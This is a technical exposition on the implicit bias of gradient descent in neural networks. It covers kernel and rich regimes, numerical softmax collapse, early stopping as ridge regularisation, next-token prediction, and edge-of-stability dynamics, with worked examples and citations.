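Training picks the exact fit that minimises Q_μ, which is generally not the one whose weights u lie closest to their starting values, as it would be in least squares. Woodworth and colleagues derived the function that training would minimise if it did pick the closest weights. This function has the same two limits as Q_μ but a different shape in between, and it approaches the ℓ1 norm at much larger values of α.

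Whether the model generalises can depend on which norm applies. In a regression problem where only r of the d inputs matter, the ℓ1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples to generalise, while the ℓ2 solution needs on the order of d, although both fit the training data equally well.

### Worked numbers

With a single training example, the depth-two formula is exact at every α and ε. Take the input (1, 0.5) with label +1. The ℓ2 solution has w₂/w₁ = 0.5 and the ℓ1 solution has w₂ = 0. In between,

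w₂/w₁ = 1/(2 cosh s), where 2 sinh 2s + sinh s = 1/μ and μ = α²/log(1/ε).

Rearranged, the last equation gives the loss at which training reaches a given μ, ε = exp(−α²/μ).

| μ | w₂/w₁ | Loss at α = 0.1 | Loss at α = 1 | Loss at α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 10⁻⁴³⁴ |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 10⁻⁸⁶⁸⁶ |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰⁰ |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | about 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
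| 0.001 | 0.03 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴³⁴ | 10 to the power −4.3 million |

Suppose three runs with the same data and architecture all stop at a loss of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Their ratios are 0.03 at α = 0.1, 0.30 at α = 1 and 0.50 at α = 100. On the new input (1, −2.5), the run with α = 100 gives a negative score and the other two give positive scores, even though all three runs have the same limit as time goes to infinity.

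Moroshko and colleagues obtain similar figures for a dataset of three points. At α = 100, leaving the neighbourhood of the ℓ2 solution (μ = 0.5) requires a loss of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰. At α = 1, which they consider a reasonable scale, getting close to the ℓ1 solution (μ = 0.001) requires a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴. 64-bit arithmetic cannot store either loss, because its smallest positive number is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. With a constant learning rate, the one-example network at α = 1 would also need a flow time of more than 10⁴³⁰.

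Training longer has little effect on μ because μ depends on the loss only through its logarithm. Reducing the loss from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ halves μ, as does dividing α by about 1.4 at depth two.

### When the support vectors change

The Q_μ and ℓ1 results assume stable support vectors. If an example scores above the margin in the limiting classifier, its score must exceed the smallest score by at least a fixed factor from some point in the kernel regime until training stops. This assumption is needed because the effective weights accumulate contributions from every example since the start of training, whereas the Q_μ solution includes contributions only from its own support vectors. If an example is on the margin during the kernel regime and leaves it later, its earlier contribution remains in the weights.

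The ℓ2 result does not need this condition. The claim that training leaves the kernel regime at the boundary does not need it either, because the linear model almost always satisfies the condition, so a network that violates it is no longer following the linear model.

In Moroshko and colleagues' simulations, runs with α = 100 and α = 10,000 follow the predicted path on a dataset where the ℓ2 and ℓ1 solutions have the same support vectors. They start along the average input, go to the ℓ2 solution, and then follow the Q_μ solutions to the ℓ1 solution as μ falls. On another dataset the support vectors change at μ ≈ 0.04, and the runs leave the predicted path there. Runs with larger α seem to follow it a little further, but it is an open question whether a run with large enough α would follow it to the end. If several solutions share the smallest ℓ1 norm, the initial scale also affects which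 of them training reaches, even in the limit of infinite time.

At depth three or more, the condition must fail for many datasets. Lyu and Li's theorem then gives the limit as a KKT point for the sum of |wᵢ|^(2/D), which is not the ℓ1 norm. The two results are compatible only if the ℓ1 solution is also a KKT point for that sum. In depth-three simulations where it is not, runs with large α first reach the ℓ2 solution, stay near the Q_μ path for a while and then move towards the solution for the power 2/3. For these datasets, Q_μ describes an intermediate period of training but gives the wrong endpoint.

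### Smaller initialisation, greater depth

The extreme numbers above are for depth two with moderate or large α. With α = 0.001, Moroshko and colleagues find that a run is close to the ℓ1 solution at a loss of about 0.9, when training has hardly begun to fit the data.

Depth also helps. Woodworth and colleagues show that approximating the ℓ1 solution can require an exponentially small α at depth two, but only a polynomially small one from depth three. We can see the difference by changing the training input in the worked example to (1, 0.9), which makes the two coordinates almost equally useful and the sparse solution harder to reach. The table gives the loss at which w₂/w₁ falls to 0.1.

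| Depth | Loss needed if α^D = 1 | Loss needed if α^D = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 to the power −4.7 billion | 10 to the power −47 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹³⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10 | 10⁻⁶⁷ | 0.2 |

A deep network with a modest initial scale can therefore come close to the rich limit in an ordinary run.

The gradient vanishes when all the weights are zero, so training from very small weights spends a long time near that point. If α^D = 10⁻¹⁰ in the same example, the larger effective weight reaches 1 after a flow time of about 6 at depth two, 700 at depth three and 1.2 million at depth ten. Woodworth and colleagues see a tension here between generalisation and optimisation, and they expect a workable compromise at the edge of the kernel regime. In their experiments with deep non-linear networks, standard initialisation schemes put training right at that edge.

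Greater width moves a network towards the kernel regime. In a two-layer linear network of width k with random initial weights, the regime depends on the size of the initial outputs multiplied by √k. Woodworth and colleagues prove this for a special class of inputs and find the same pattern in experiments on filling in the missing entries of a matrix. A very wide network can therefore be in the kernel regime even when its initial outputs are close to zero.

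### Rounding stops training earlier

In ordinary training code, the loss rounds to zero long before its true value reaches the smallest number the format can hold. Classifiers usually compute one raw score per class, called a logit, and turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If the correct class leads the others combined by a margin m, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Standard code adds e^(−m) to 1, and once m is large enough, the sum rounds to exactly 1. The loss and the gradient for the correct class are then exactly zero.

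*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) puts this threshold at a margin of about 5.5 in 16-bit (bf16) arithmetic, 16.6 in 32-bit and 36.7 in 64-bit. The corresponding losses are about 4 × 10⁻³, 6 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶. If the score in the first worked example stopped growing at these margins, with α = 1, the ratio w₂/w₁ would end at 0.38, 0.24 and 0.17 instead of 0.

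Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call the effect Softmax Collapse and show that it can stop learning. They trained networks without weight decay to add numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113), a task on which networks often generalise long after they fit the training data. At every epoch they counted the training examples whose loss had collapsed. Test accuracy stopped improving when the collapse began, which happened earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic. With the smallest training set, the collapse began before test accuracy had improved at all. Setting the correct-class gradients to zero stopped generalisation in much the same way, which supports the view that the collapse causes generalisation to stop.

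Prieto and colleagues also replaced softmax with a function that grows linearly instead of exponentially, and the networks then generalised without weight decay. This is weaker evidence about the max-margin limit, because the replacement gives the loss a polynomial tail and the theorems here assume an exponential one. Barron and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by computing the same loss in a way that avoids the rounding. On the task a² + b² modulo 97, again without weight decay, the standard and corrected versions both got to 61% test accuracy. When the margin reached the 32-bit threshold, the standard version fell to 23%, while the corrected one went on to reach 85%.

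The drop comes from the optimiser, a variant of Adam, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. That average decays while the gradients are close to zero, so when some of them grow again, the next step is far too large.

The corrected loss works up to a margin of about 88 in 32-bit arithmetic. In the worked example at α = 1, w₂/w₁ would still be 0.11 at that margin. Researchers who study the limit itself avoid this numerical floor by never storing the loss. Moroshko and colleagues divide the gradient by the loss and subtract the smallest score from every exponent before computing anything. Lyu and Li measure each loss relative to that of the previous epoch.

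### Beyond diagonal networks

No result for general deep networks gives a boundary as explicit as exp(−Θ(α^D)), but some of the same behaviour appears in wide two-layer networks. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) study networks with one hidden layer of infinite width. They show that if training converges in direction, the limit has the largest margin relative to a norm that favours functions built from few neurons. When the initial weights have a large variance, the same run goes through an early phase of kernel behaviour. Their theorem assumes the convergence and does not give the length of the kernel phase.

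*Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow on Separable Data* (Pesme, Dragomir and Flammarion, 2024) explains why the initial scale α disappears from the limit. It analyses linear classifiers under mirror flow, a generalisation of gradient flow that measures distances with a chosen function called the potential. The depth-two diagonal network is one instance, and α sets the shape of its potential near zero. Pesme and colleagues prove that the limiting direction depends only on the potential's shape far from zero, where α no longer matters. They leave the speed of convergence open.

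Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend the analysis to deep homogeneous networks and estimate the waiting time. For the potential of the diagonal network, with a smoothing parameter δ and n weights, the waiting time is of order exp((√δ·n)^D). In the depth-two diagonal network, √δ equals 2α² and the effective classifier is linear in w, so D is 1. By this estimate, log(1/ε) must be comparable to α² times the number of weights, which is consistent with the boundary that Moroshko and colleagues found. Jacobs and Montúfar also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a different potential. With strong smoothing, the weights looked like those from plain gradient descent, although the theoretical limit was the same as with weak smoothing.

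*Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations* (2024) proves that when a network's initial weights are very small, they can settle into a direction while still close to zero. That direction is a KKT point of a different problem from the margin problem. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), the sparsity pattern that forms at this stage persists through the next phase of training, after the weights have escaped from zero. An early direction can therefore affect the network in a way that a theorem about the end of training does not describe.

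### What to measure in a real run

The most direct check is whether the features changed. Moroshko and colleagues compute the tangent kernel, the matrix of inner products ∇f(θ; x)·∇f(θ; x′) over pairs of inputs, at the start of training and again later, and report 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two matrices. This value stays near zero in the kernel regime, so a clearly larger value means that training has left it. The inputs should include some from outside the training set, because the kernel on the training inputs alone can miss the change. In the one-example network, that kernel is a single positive number, so its cosine similarity stays at 1 even as the solution moves from the ℓ2 to the ℓ1 limit.

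A large kernel distance does not show that the run is near the rich limit. The most useful test for that is to repeat the run with a different α and stop at the same loss. Near either limit, a moderate change in α barely changes the classifier, unless there are several possible endpoints. If the predictions on new inputs shift, the run lies between the limits. For a homogeneous network, multiplying the output by a constant changes the dynamics in the same way as rescaling the initial weights, and is often easier. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) varies the output scale and finds, as expected, that generalisation improves more near zero loss where the bias towards sparsity is stronger.

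It also helps to record the numerical format of the loss and the share of training examples whose loss is exactly zero. If that share is large, further epochs no longer follow the gradient flow that the theorems describe.

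## What training selects when it stops before zero loss

The previous sections covered runs that continue after fitting the training data. Many runs end without an exact fit, because someone stops training to save time or avoid fitting noise, or because the data contain contradictions that no model could fit. A formula for choosing among exact fits cannot describe the final weights of these runs. For least squares, however, the weights have an exact description at every stopping time.

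### Early stopping in least squares

When a linear model starts from zero weights and the loss is half the mean squared error, stopping gradient descent after t small steps of size η has much the same effect as training to completion with an ℓ2 penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² added to the loss, where λ = 1/(ηt). Regression with this penalty is called ridge regression.

Early-stopped gradient flow and ridge regression both shrink the minimum-norm least-squares solution by an amount that depends on the direction. The directions are the eigenvectors of the matrix of average products of input coordinates, and each eigenvalue s is the mean square of the inputs' components along its eigenvector. Let c* be the minimum-norm solution's component in one of these directions, and c the current component. Starting from zero, gradient flow changes c at a rate of s(c* − c), which gives c = (1 − e^(−sηt))c*. Ridge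 regression minimises ½s(c − c*)² + ½λc², which gives c = c*·s/(s + λ). At ηt = 10, for instance after 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.01, λ is 0.1 and the two methods give the following results.

| Eigenvalue s | Share of c* with early stopping | Share of c* with ridge | Penalty that would match early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

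In directions where the inputs vary a lot, the run has practically reached the minimum-norm solution. In directions where the eigenvalue is 0.01, it has covered less than a tenth of the distance and would need to continue until ηt ≈ 460 to cover 99%. The minimum-norm theorem is therefore accurate for some directions of an unfinished run but nearly useless for others.

The last column comes from *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018), which shows that the early-stopped weights exactly minimise the loss plus a quadratic penalty. The penalty's strength in each direction is s/(e^(sηt) − 1), so it depends on the stopping time and the inputs. The early-stopped weights balance this penalty against the training error instead of being chosen from among exact fits.

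The two shrinkage factors never differ by more than about 30%. Ali and colleagues use this to prove that the expected squared distance from the true weights under early stopping is at most 1.69 times that under ridge at λ = 1/(ηt). If each method uses its best setting and the true weights have no preferred direction, the ratio lies between 1 and 1.22. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the best results of the two methods differed by 0.4%.

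Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that, on any linear regression problem with a correctly specified model, gradient descent with a suitable stopping time has prediction error at most a constant factor larger than ridge regression's. On some problems, ridge is worse by a power of the sample size, even with the best λ. But *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds settings where the best penalty comes close to the lowest achievable error and the best stopping time does not. These results are compatible because the first comparison ignores constant factors, which matter in the second. No such ranking holds between full-batch gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once, since either can be worse than the other by a power of the sample size.

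The link also extends beyond the ℓ2 norm. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) connects early-stopped mirror descent, the discrete form of mirror flow, to a penalty that measures distance using the algorithm's potential.

### When the limit is a worse predictor

In classification with noisy labels, the max-margin theorem can be correct about the limit of training while the classifier from a much earlier step predicts better. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) analyse such a case in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. The inputs x are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ. Each label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w*·x)), where w* is a vector of true weights, and −1 otherwise. The score w*·x has limited variance, so even w* misclassifies a substantial share of new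 examples. But the inputs vary in at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, so some linear classifier almost surely fits every training label, including the noisy ones.

The training set is therefore separable although the distribution it comes from is not. As the weights grow along the max-margin direction, every predicted probability moves towards 0 or 1. If the true probability of the label +1 at some input is 0.7, the best score there is log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, with an expected loss of 0.61. At a score of 10 the expected loss is 3, and at a score of 100 it is 30, because three labels in ten are −1. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected logistic loss on new data goes to infinity as training continues. The calibration error, the mean squared difference between predicted and true probabilities, stays above a positive constant.

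Early-stopped weights avoid this because they stay short. For a convex loss L and small enough steps, every weight vector u satisfies

‖w(t) − u‖²/(2ηt) + L(w(t)) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt).

Suppose u is w* and training stops as soon as the training loss is no higher than that of w*. One step earlier, the loss was at least as high as that of w*, so the inequality gives ‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖w*‖ at that step, and the weights are at most twice as long as w*. By standard generalisation bounds, weights this short with a training loss this low do nearly as well as w* on new data. As the number of examples grows, the expected loss approaches its minimum and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. Keeping only part of w* extends the argument to problems where w* has infinite length.

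Rescaling the limiting classifier's weights would make its probabilities less extreme but would not change its direction, which can also be poor. Wu and colleagues consider problems with n examples and on the order of n log n dimensions, where few input directions affect the label. With high probability, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an error rate above the lowest possible one by at least a constant times 1/√(log n). Reducing this excess to ε takes a number of examples exponential in 1/ε². Ignoring constants, an excess of 0.1 would take e¹⁰⁰ examples, or about 10⁴³.

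Early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many examples under weak conditions. For example, if the eigenvalues of Σ fall as 1/i² and w* has finite length, the bound on the early-stopped classifier's excess error falls as n^(−1/3), apart from logarithmic factors. The lower bound for exact fits applies to other classifiers as well as the max-margin one. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the max-margin classifier's excess error may not fall at all.

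Their simulation uses 1,000 training examples in 2,000 dimensions. The eigenvalues are 1/i², and the true weights w* are 1 in the first 100 dimensions and 0 in the others. Even w* gets about 29% of labels wrong, so roughly 290 of the training labels disagree with the true classifier, and any exact fit has to reproduce them all. At a well-chosen stopping time, the loss and error on new data are both close to the lowest possible values. Both rise as gradient descent starts to fit every training label.

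The stopping rule in the theorems uses w*, which is known only in simulations. Wu and colleagues therefore describe their result as a guarantee for the best-tuned stopping time, not as a practical algorithm. Someone training a classifier would have to choose the stopping time using held-out data, and the theorems don't cover mistakes in that choice.

This is consistent with Shamir's guarantee that longer training never worsens the bound on test error, because that guarantee assumes no label noise. Other researchers have found noisy, high-dimensional problems on which the max-margin classifier predicts well, an effect known as benign overfitting. The max-margin theorem holds whether or not the max-margin classifier predicts well, so it can't be used to choose between the limit and an earlier checkpoint.

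### How far the stopping path is from the ℓ2 path

The inequality above also links early stopping to the ℓ2 penalty for any smooth convex loss. Let u be the weights that minimise L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², with λ = 1/(ηt). The inequality becomes

(λ/2)‖w(t) − u‖² + L(w(t)) ≤ L(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖².

The penalised loss curves upwards with strength at least λ in every direction, and u is its minimum, so

L(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖² + (λ/2)‖w(t) − u‖² ≤ L(w(t)) + (λ/2)‖w(t)‖².

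Adding the two gives ‖w(t) − u‖ ≤ ‖w(t)‖/√2, so the early-stopped weights are between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised weights, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees.

These bounds hold at every stopping time, but they allow large differences. Two linear classifiers 45 degrees apart disagree on a quarter of all inputs if the inputs have no preferred direction. The paths can be much closer than this. In the least-squares example at ηt = 10, with c* = 1 in all three directions, the lengths differ by a factor of 1.14 and the angle is 3.5 degrees.

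On separable data, the angle between the two paths goes to zero because both approach the max-margin direction. The distance between them also goes to zero for a suitable choice of λ at each time, if the support vectors span all the training inputs. Wu and colleagues show that this condition matters with an example of two inputs, (γ, 0) and (γ, γ₂), both labelled +1, with 0 < γ₂ < γ < 1. For these inputs, the distance grows without limit for every choice of λ, although extremely slowly.

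### Data that no classifier can separate

The max-margin theorem does not cover data in which the same input appears with both labels. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and the input 1 appears 70 times with the label +1 and 30 times with −1. The logistic loss is lowest at w = log(70/30) ≈ 0.85, where the predicted probability of +1 is 0.7. Gradient descent converges to this value, so the prediction does not keep becoming more extreme with longer training.

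Many datasets lie between this case and full separability. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, show that any dataset splits uniquely into a separable part and a remainder. An example belongs to the separable part if some weight vector gives it a positive score without giving any other example a negative one. In the remainder, any vector that gives one example a positive score gives another a negative score. The loss on the remainder has a unique finite minimizer v within the space these examples span.

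Gradient descent approaches the ray v + ru, with r growing as log t. The direction u has the largest margin on the separable part of the data among all directions that leave the scores of the rest unchanged. If the whole dataset is separable, v is zero and this is the ordinary max-margin result. If no part of the dataset is separable, the ray reduces to the point v.

An example with two weights shows why both parts matter in a finite run. The input (0, 1) appears with 70 positive and 30 negative labels, and one other example, (1, 0), has the label +1. Under gradient flow from zero, w₂ settles at 0.85 within a flow time of a few dozen, while w₁ keeps growing as log t. The direction of the weights converges to (1, 0), which gives the repeated input a score of zero and so a probability of 0.5, whereas the actual weights predict 0.7. On the new input (−0.1, 1), the limiting direction gives a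 negative score, but the trained classifier's score stays positive until w₁ passes 8.5, at a flow time of about 480,000.

Ji and Telgarsky find that a similar difference in speed holds in general. With a learning rate that falls as 1/√t, the squared error in v shrinks at least as fast as log²t/√t, while their bound for the direction shrinks only as log log t/log t. The finite part may therefore be the more reliable prediction in an unfinished run.

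### Next-token prediction

Text is not separable either, because the same words can be followed by different ones. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the preceding text. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the actual next token. The loss is lowest when the model predicts the frequency of every possible next token exactly, and even then it equals the entropy of those frequencies, which is above zero.

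Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, analyses a simplified model in which a fixed vector of d numbers represents each context and only the final layer learns, a matrix that turns the vector into one logit per token. For the loss to approach its lowest possible value, the differences between the logits of tokens that have followed a context must approach the logarithms of their frequency ratios, for every context. Finite weights can achieve this. The probabilities of tokens that have never followed the context must also approach zero, which requires the weights to go to infinity.

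If the data allow it, gradient descent both matches the observed token frequencies and separates tokens that have followed a context from tokens that have not. One part of the weight matrix converges to a finite value that reproduces the frequencies. The rest grows without bound in the direction that separates the two groups of tokens by the largest margin without changing those frequencies.

In a simple example, a single context, represented by the number 1, is followed by "doctor" in two thirds of cases, "lawyer" in one third and "run" never. The lowest possible loss is 0.637. If the weights start at zero, the difference between the logits of "doctor" and "lawyer" converges to log 2, or 0.69. The logit for "run" keeps falling relative to the other two, and its probability at a late training time t is about 2/(3t). The direction of the three weights converges to that of (1, 1, −2), which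 makes "doctor" and "lawyer" equally likely and so loses the information that "doctor" is twice as common.

The theorem shows what a max-margin result for text could look like, but its setting is very different from that of a real language model. The data allow both parts if the context vectors are linearly independent and d exceeds the number of distinct contexts, but a training corpus has vastly more contexts than a model has dimensions in its final layer. Thrampoulidis notes that a non-linear model could meet the conditions with a smaller d, but the theorem keeps the context vectors fixed, whereas a real model learns them.

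The theorem also assumes endless training on one dataset. In a single pass over fresh text, the loss on each passage is computed before the model trains on it, so training loss tracks loss on new text. The model therefore cannot lower this loss to zero by memorising what came next, even if a long context occurs only once in the corpus. The uncertainty of the language itself limits how low the loss can go.

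### Equal loss and unequal transfer

Language models learn general features in pretraining that developers then use for other tasks. Two models can predict text equally well with different features. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested whether the difference matters. They studied masked language models, which fill in missing tokens using the text on both sides. Some of their training text came from artificial generators with known probabilities, so they could compute the lowest possible loss and train models that came close to it.

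One generator was a probabilistic grammar. After pretraining, a classifier had to use the model's features to identify grammatical symbols in the sentences. The table compares ordinary training of a 235-million-parameter transformer, training with an added objective designed to spoil the features without raising the loss, and a hypothetical look-up table whose features are the correct probabilities.

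| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training that spoils the features | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table has the lowest possible loss but the least useful features. So even a theorem that determined every output probability of a language model would not determine how well the model transfers to other tasks.

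The look-up table and the spoiling objective are artificial, and they show mainly that bad solutions exist. Liu and colleagues also found differences in more ordinary runs. Accuracy on other tasks kept rising after the pretraining loss had levelled off. On the artificial datasets, larger models scored 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points higher than smaller ones at nearly equal loss. On a corpus of books, two models with 330 million parameters both reached a loss of 1.85. After fine-tuning on a language-understanding task, the one trained with weight decay and dropout scored 84.4% and the other scored 83.0%. This gap is small, and it is not strictly a case of implicit bias, because weight decay and dropout are explicit regularisation. The difference between checkpoints of a single run is closer to implicit bias.

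Newer evidence on large models is mixed. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints and found that models trained on the same data to the same loss also have closely matching losses on other tasks. Model size and optimiser settings had little or no effect on this relationship, and switching from a transformer to another architecture had a limited effect. But they measured the losses without further training, and the common training methods they compared may all have similar biases.

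*Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the training algorithm to favour weights at which gradients from different data sources point in similar directions, although the loss contains no term for this. The method takes small steps on successive batches in a copy of the model, then uses the total movement as the gradient for the real update. A model with 3 billion parameters trained this way reached a validation loss of 1.602, against 1.606 with the standard AdamW optimiser. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 37.1% to 40.3%, and accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 44% to 59%, but accuracy on one science benchmark fell from 32.8% to 29.6%.

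The average loss on the benchmarks changed much less, from 1.633 to 1.601. This may explain part of the disagreement with Mayilvahanan and colleagues, since two models can have similar losses and still differ noticeably in how many problems they solve. A stronger version of the method aligned the gradients further, but it raised the validation loss to 1.622 and lost most of the gain in accuracy.

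Fine-tuning can reveal further differences. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that the weight decay that gave the lowest pretraining loss often didn't give the best results after fine-tuning. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports 80% less forgetting on StarCoder, a code dataset, at the same fine-tuning loss when pretraining favours flat minima. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The paper also cites earlier work in which longer pretraining lowered the loss but made the model worse after further training, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues saw in their smaller models.

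Liu and colleagues also attributed better transfer to flatness, which they measured by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. Among models with equal loss, a lower trace was associated with higher accuracy. They proved that stochastic gradient descent is biased towards flatter minima in language modelling. Because the correct token remains uncertain, the gradients of individual batches do not vanish at the minimum, and this noise moves the weights towards flatter regions. Thrampoulidis objects that the proof relies on a result for regression with a single numerical label, and that this result does not cover the cross-entropy loss.

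*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested both steps of this explanation in fine-tuning experiments. A related measure of curvature fell as the ratio of learning rate to batch size rose, as the theory predicts. But among models with equal loss, the measure did not reliably rank them by performance on other tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute their gains to a different property, how close the best weights for each data source are to one another. Researchers therefore do not yet agree on which quantity a theorem about pretraining would have to predict.

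## What the learning rate and its schedule change

The theorems for deep networks describe gradient flow, but a real run takes finite steps, often with an optimiser such as Adam and a learning rate that changes during training. For plain gradient descent, the quantity to check is the learning rate multiplied by the curvature of the loss. For Adam, the speed at which the learning rate decays matters, and the critical speeds depend on the network's degree of homogeneity D.

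### How finite steps modify the loss

Gradient descent computes the gradient once and follows it for a whole step, whereas gradient flow keeps adjusting its direction along the way. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Starting from θ, gradient flow reaches the following point after time η, apart from terms of order η³:

θ − η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L.

One step of gradient descent reaches θ − η∇L. Backward error analysis looks for a slightly different flow that passes closer to the gradient descent steps. Adding a correction ηv to the flow's velocity moves the endpoint by about η²v, which cancels the difference if v = −½H∇L. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so v equals −¼∇‖∇L‖². The corrected flow is therefore gradient flow on the modified loss

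L(θ) + (η/4)‖∇L(θ)‖².

Barrett and Dherin (2020) derived this loss in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* and showed that one step of gradient descent stays within order η³ of gradient flow on it, compared with η² for gradient flow on the original loss. The extra term is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so every exact fit remains a minimum, but the term changes the path and therefore which exact fit training reaches.

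Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model whose output is abx, where a and b are weights. With the single training example x = 1, y = 1, the loss is ½(1 − ab)², and every point with ab = 1 fits the example exactly. Gradient flow never changes a² − b². If the error is r = 1 − ab, a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², so the two weights end up closer in size than under gradient flow. These are the results for training that starts from a = 2, b = 0.

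| Learning rate | Final weights | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | (2.06, 0.49) | 4.47 |
| 0.1 | (2.04, 0.49) | 4.42 |
| 0.4 | (1.83, 0.55) | 3.65 |
| 0.5 | (1.46, 0.68) | 2.61 |

At an exact fit, a² + b² is also the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. Larger steps therefore lead to flatter minima in this model, as Barrett and Dherin predicted. This result does not hold for every optimiser. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) applies the same analysis to Adam and finds a correction that involves the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries and typically works against reducing that sum.

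### When the modified loss stops being accurate

The one-dimensional loss ½Sx², which has curvature S, shows where the approximation fails. Each gradient descent step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. Over the same time, gradient flow multiplies x by e^(−ηS), and the modified flow multiplies it by e^(−ηS − (ηS)²/2).

| ηS | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Modified flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
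| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 1.9 | −0.90 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 2.1 | −1.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

When ηS > 1, gradient descent jumps across the minimum at every step. A flow on a line cannot cross the minimum because it would stop there. Adding higher-order corrections to the flow does not help, because they form the series for −log(1 − ηS), which diverges when ηS > 1.

For general losses, Barrett and Dherin give a limit on the learning rate that depends on the size of the gradient near the starting point. They did not compute this limit, but took their experiments as evidence that ordinary learning rates often fall below it. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) points out that the analysis also assumes the gradient is analytic near the current weights. A ReLU network violates this assumption wherever a unit switches on or off.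 *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) notes that the corrected flow is built to match a single step. Small errors may therefore accumulate over a long run.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) tested the modified loss on neural networks. While training was stable, gradient flow on the modified loss approximated gradient descent slightly better than gradient flow on the original loss did. But most of the difference between gradient descent and ordinary gradient flow arose later, when the modified loss no longer gave a good approximation.

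### The edge of stability

The last two rows of the table lie on either side of a second threshold, ηS = 2. At ηS = 1.9 the oscillation shrinks, and at 2.1 it grows. For a network, the relevant curvature is the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of H. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

Neural networks often reach this threshold without diverging. Cohen and colleagues trained a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10 with full batches, squared error and a learning rate of 0.01, so the threshold was 200. The sharpness rose to 200 by about step 2,900. The weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, and the loss went up. The sharpness soon fell below 200 and the swings died down. This cycle repeated for the rest of training, while the loss fell over longer periods. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

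The sharpness falls because of the oscillation itself. If the weights are displaced by x along the steepest direction u, the gradient there is approximately

∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S.

The second term changes sign with x, so it produces the swings and averages out. The third term has the same sign on both sides, so every step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness. Averaged over the swings, the motion follows

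dθ/dt = −∇L − ½σ²∇S,

where σ² is the mean square of x. Cohen and colleagues choose σ² so that the sharpness stays at 2/η. If several directions reach the threshold at once, a similar correction stops the curvature from rising further in any of them. The result, which they call a central flow, is gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. The learning rate therefore sets the boundary of this region as well as the speed of training.

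In the two-weight example, gradient descent at a rate of 0.5 cannot converge to gradient flow's endpoint, because the curvature there is 4.47 and the stability threshold is 4. At a rate of 0.4 the threshold is 5, so the endpoint would be stable, but the finite steps still lead elsewhere. A stable endpoint is therefore not enough to show that gradient descent follows the flow.

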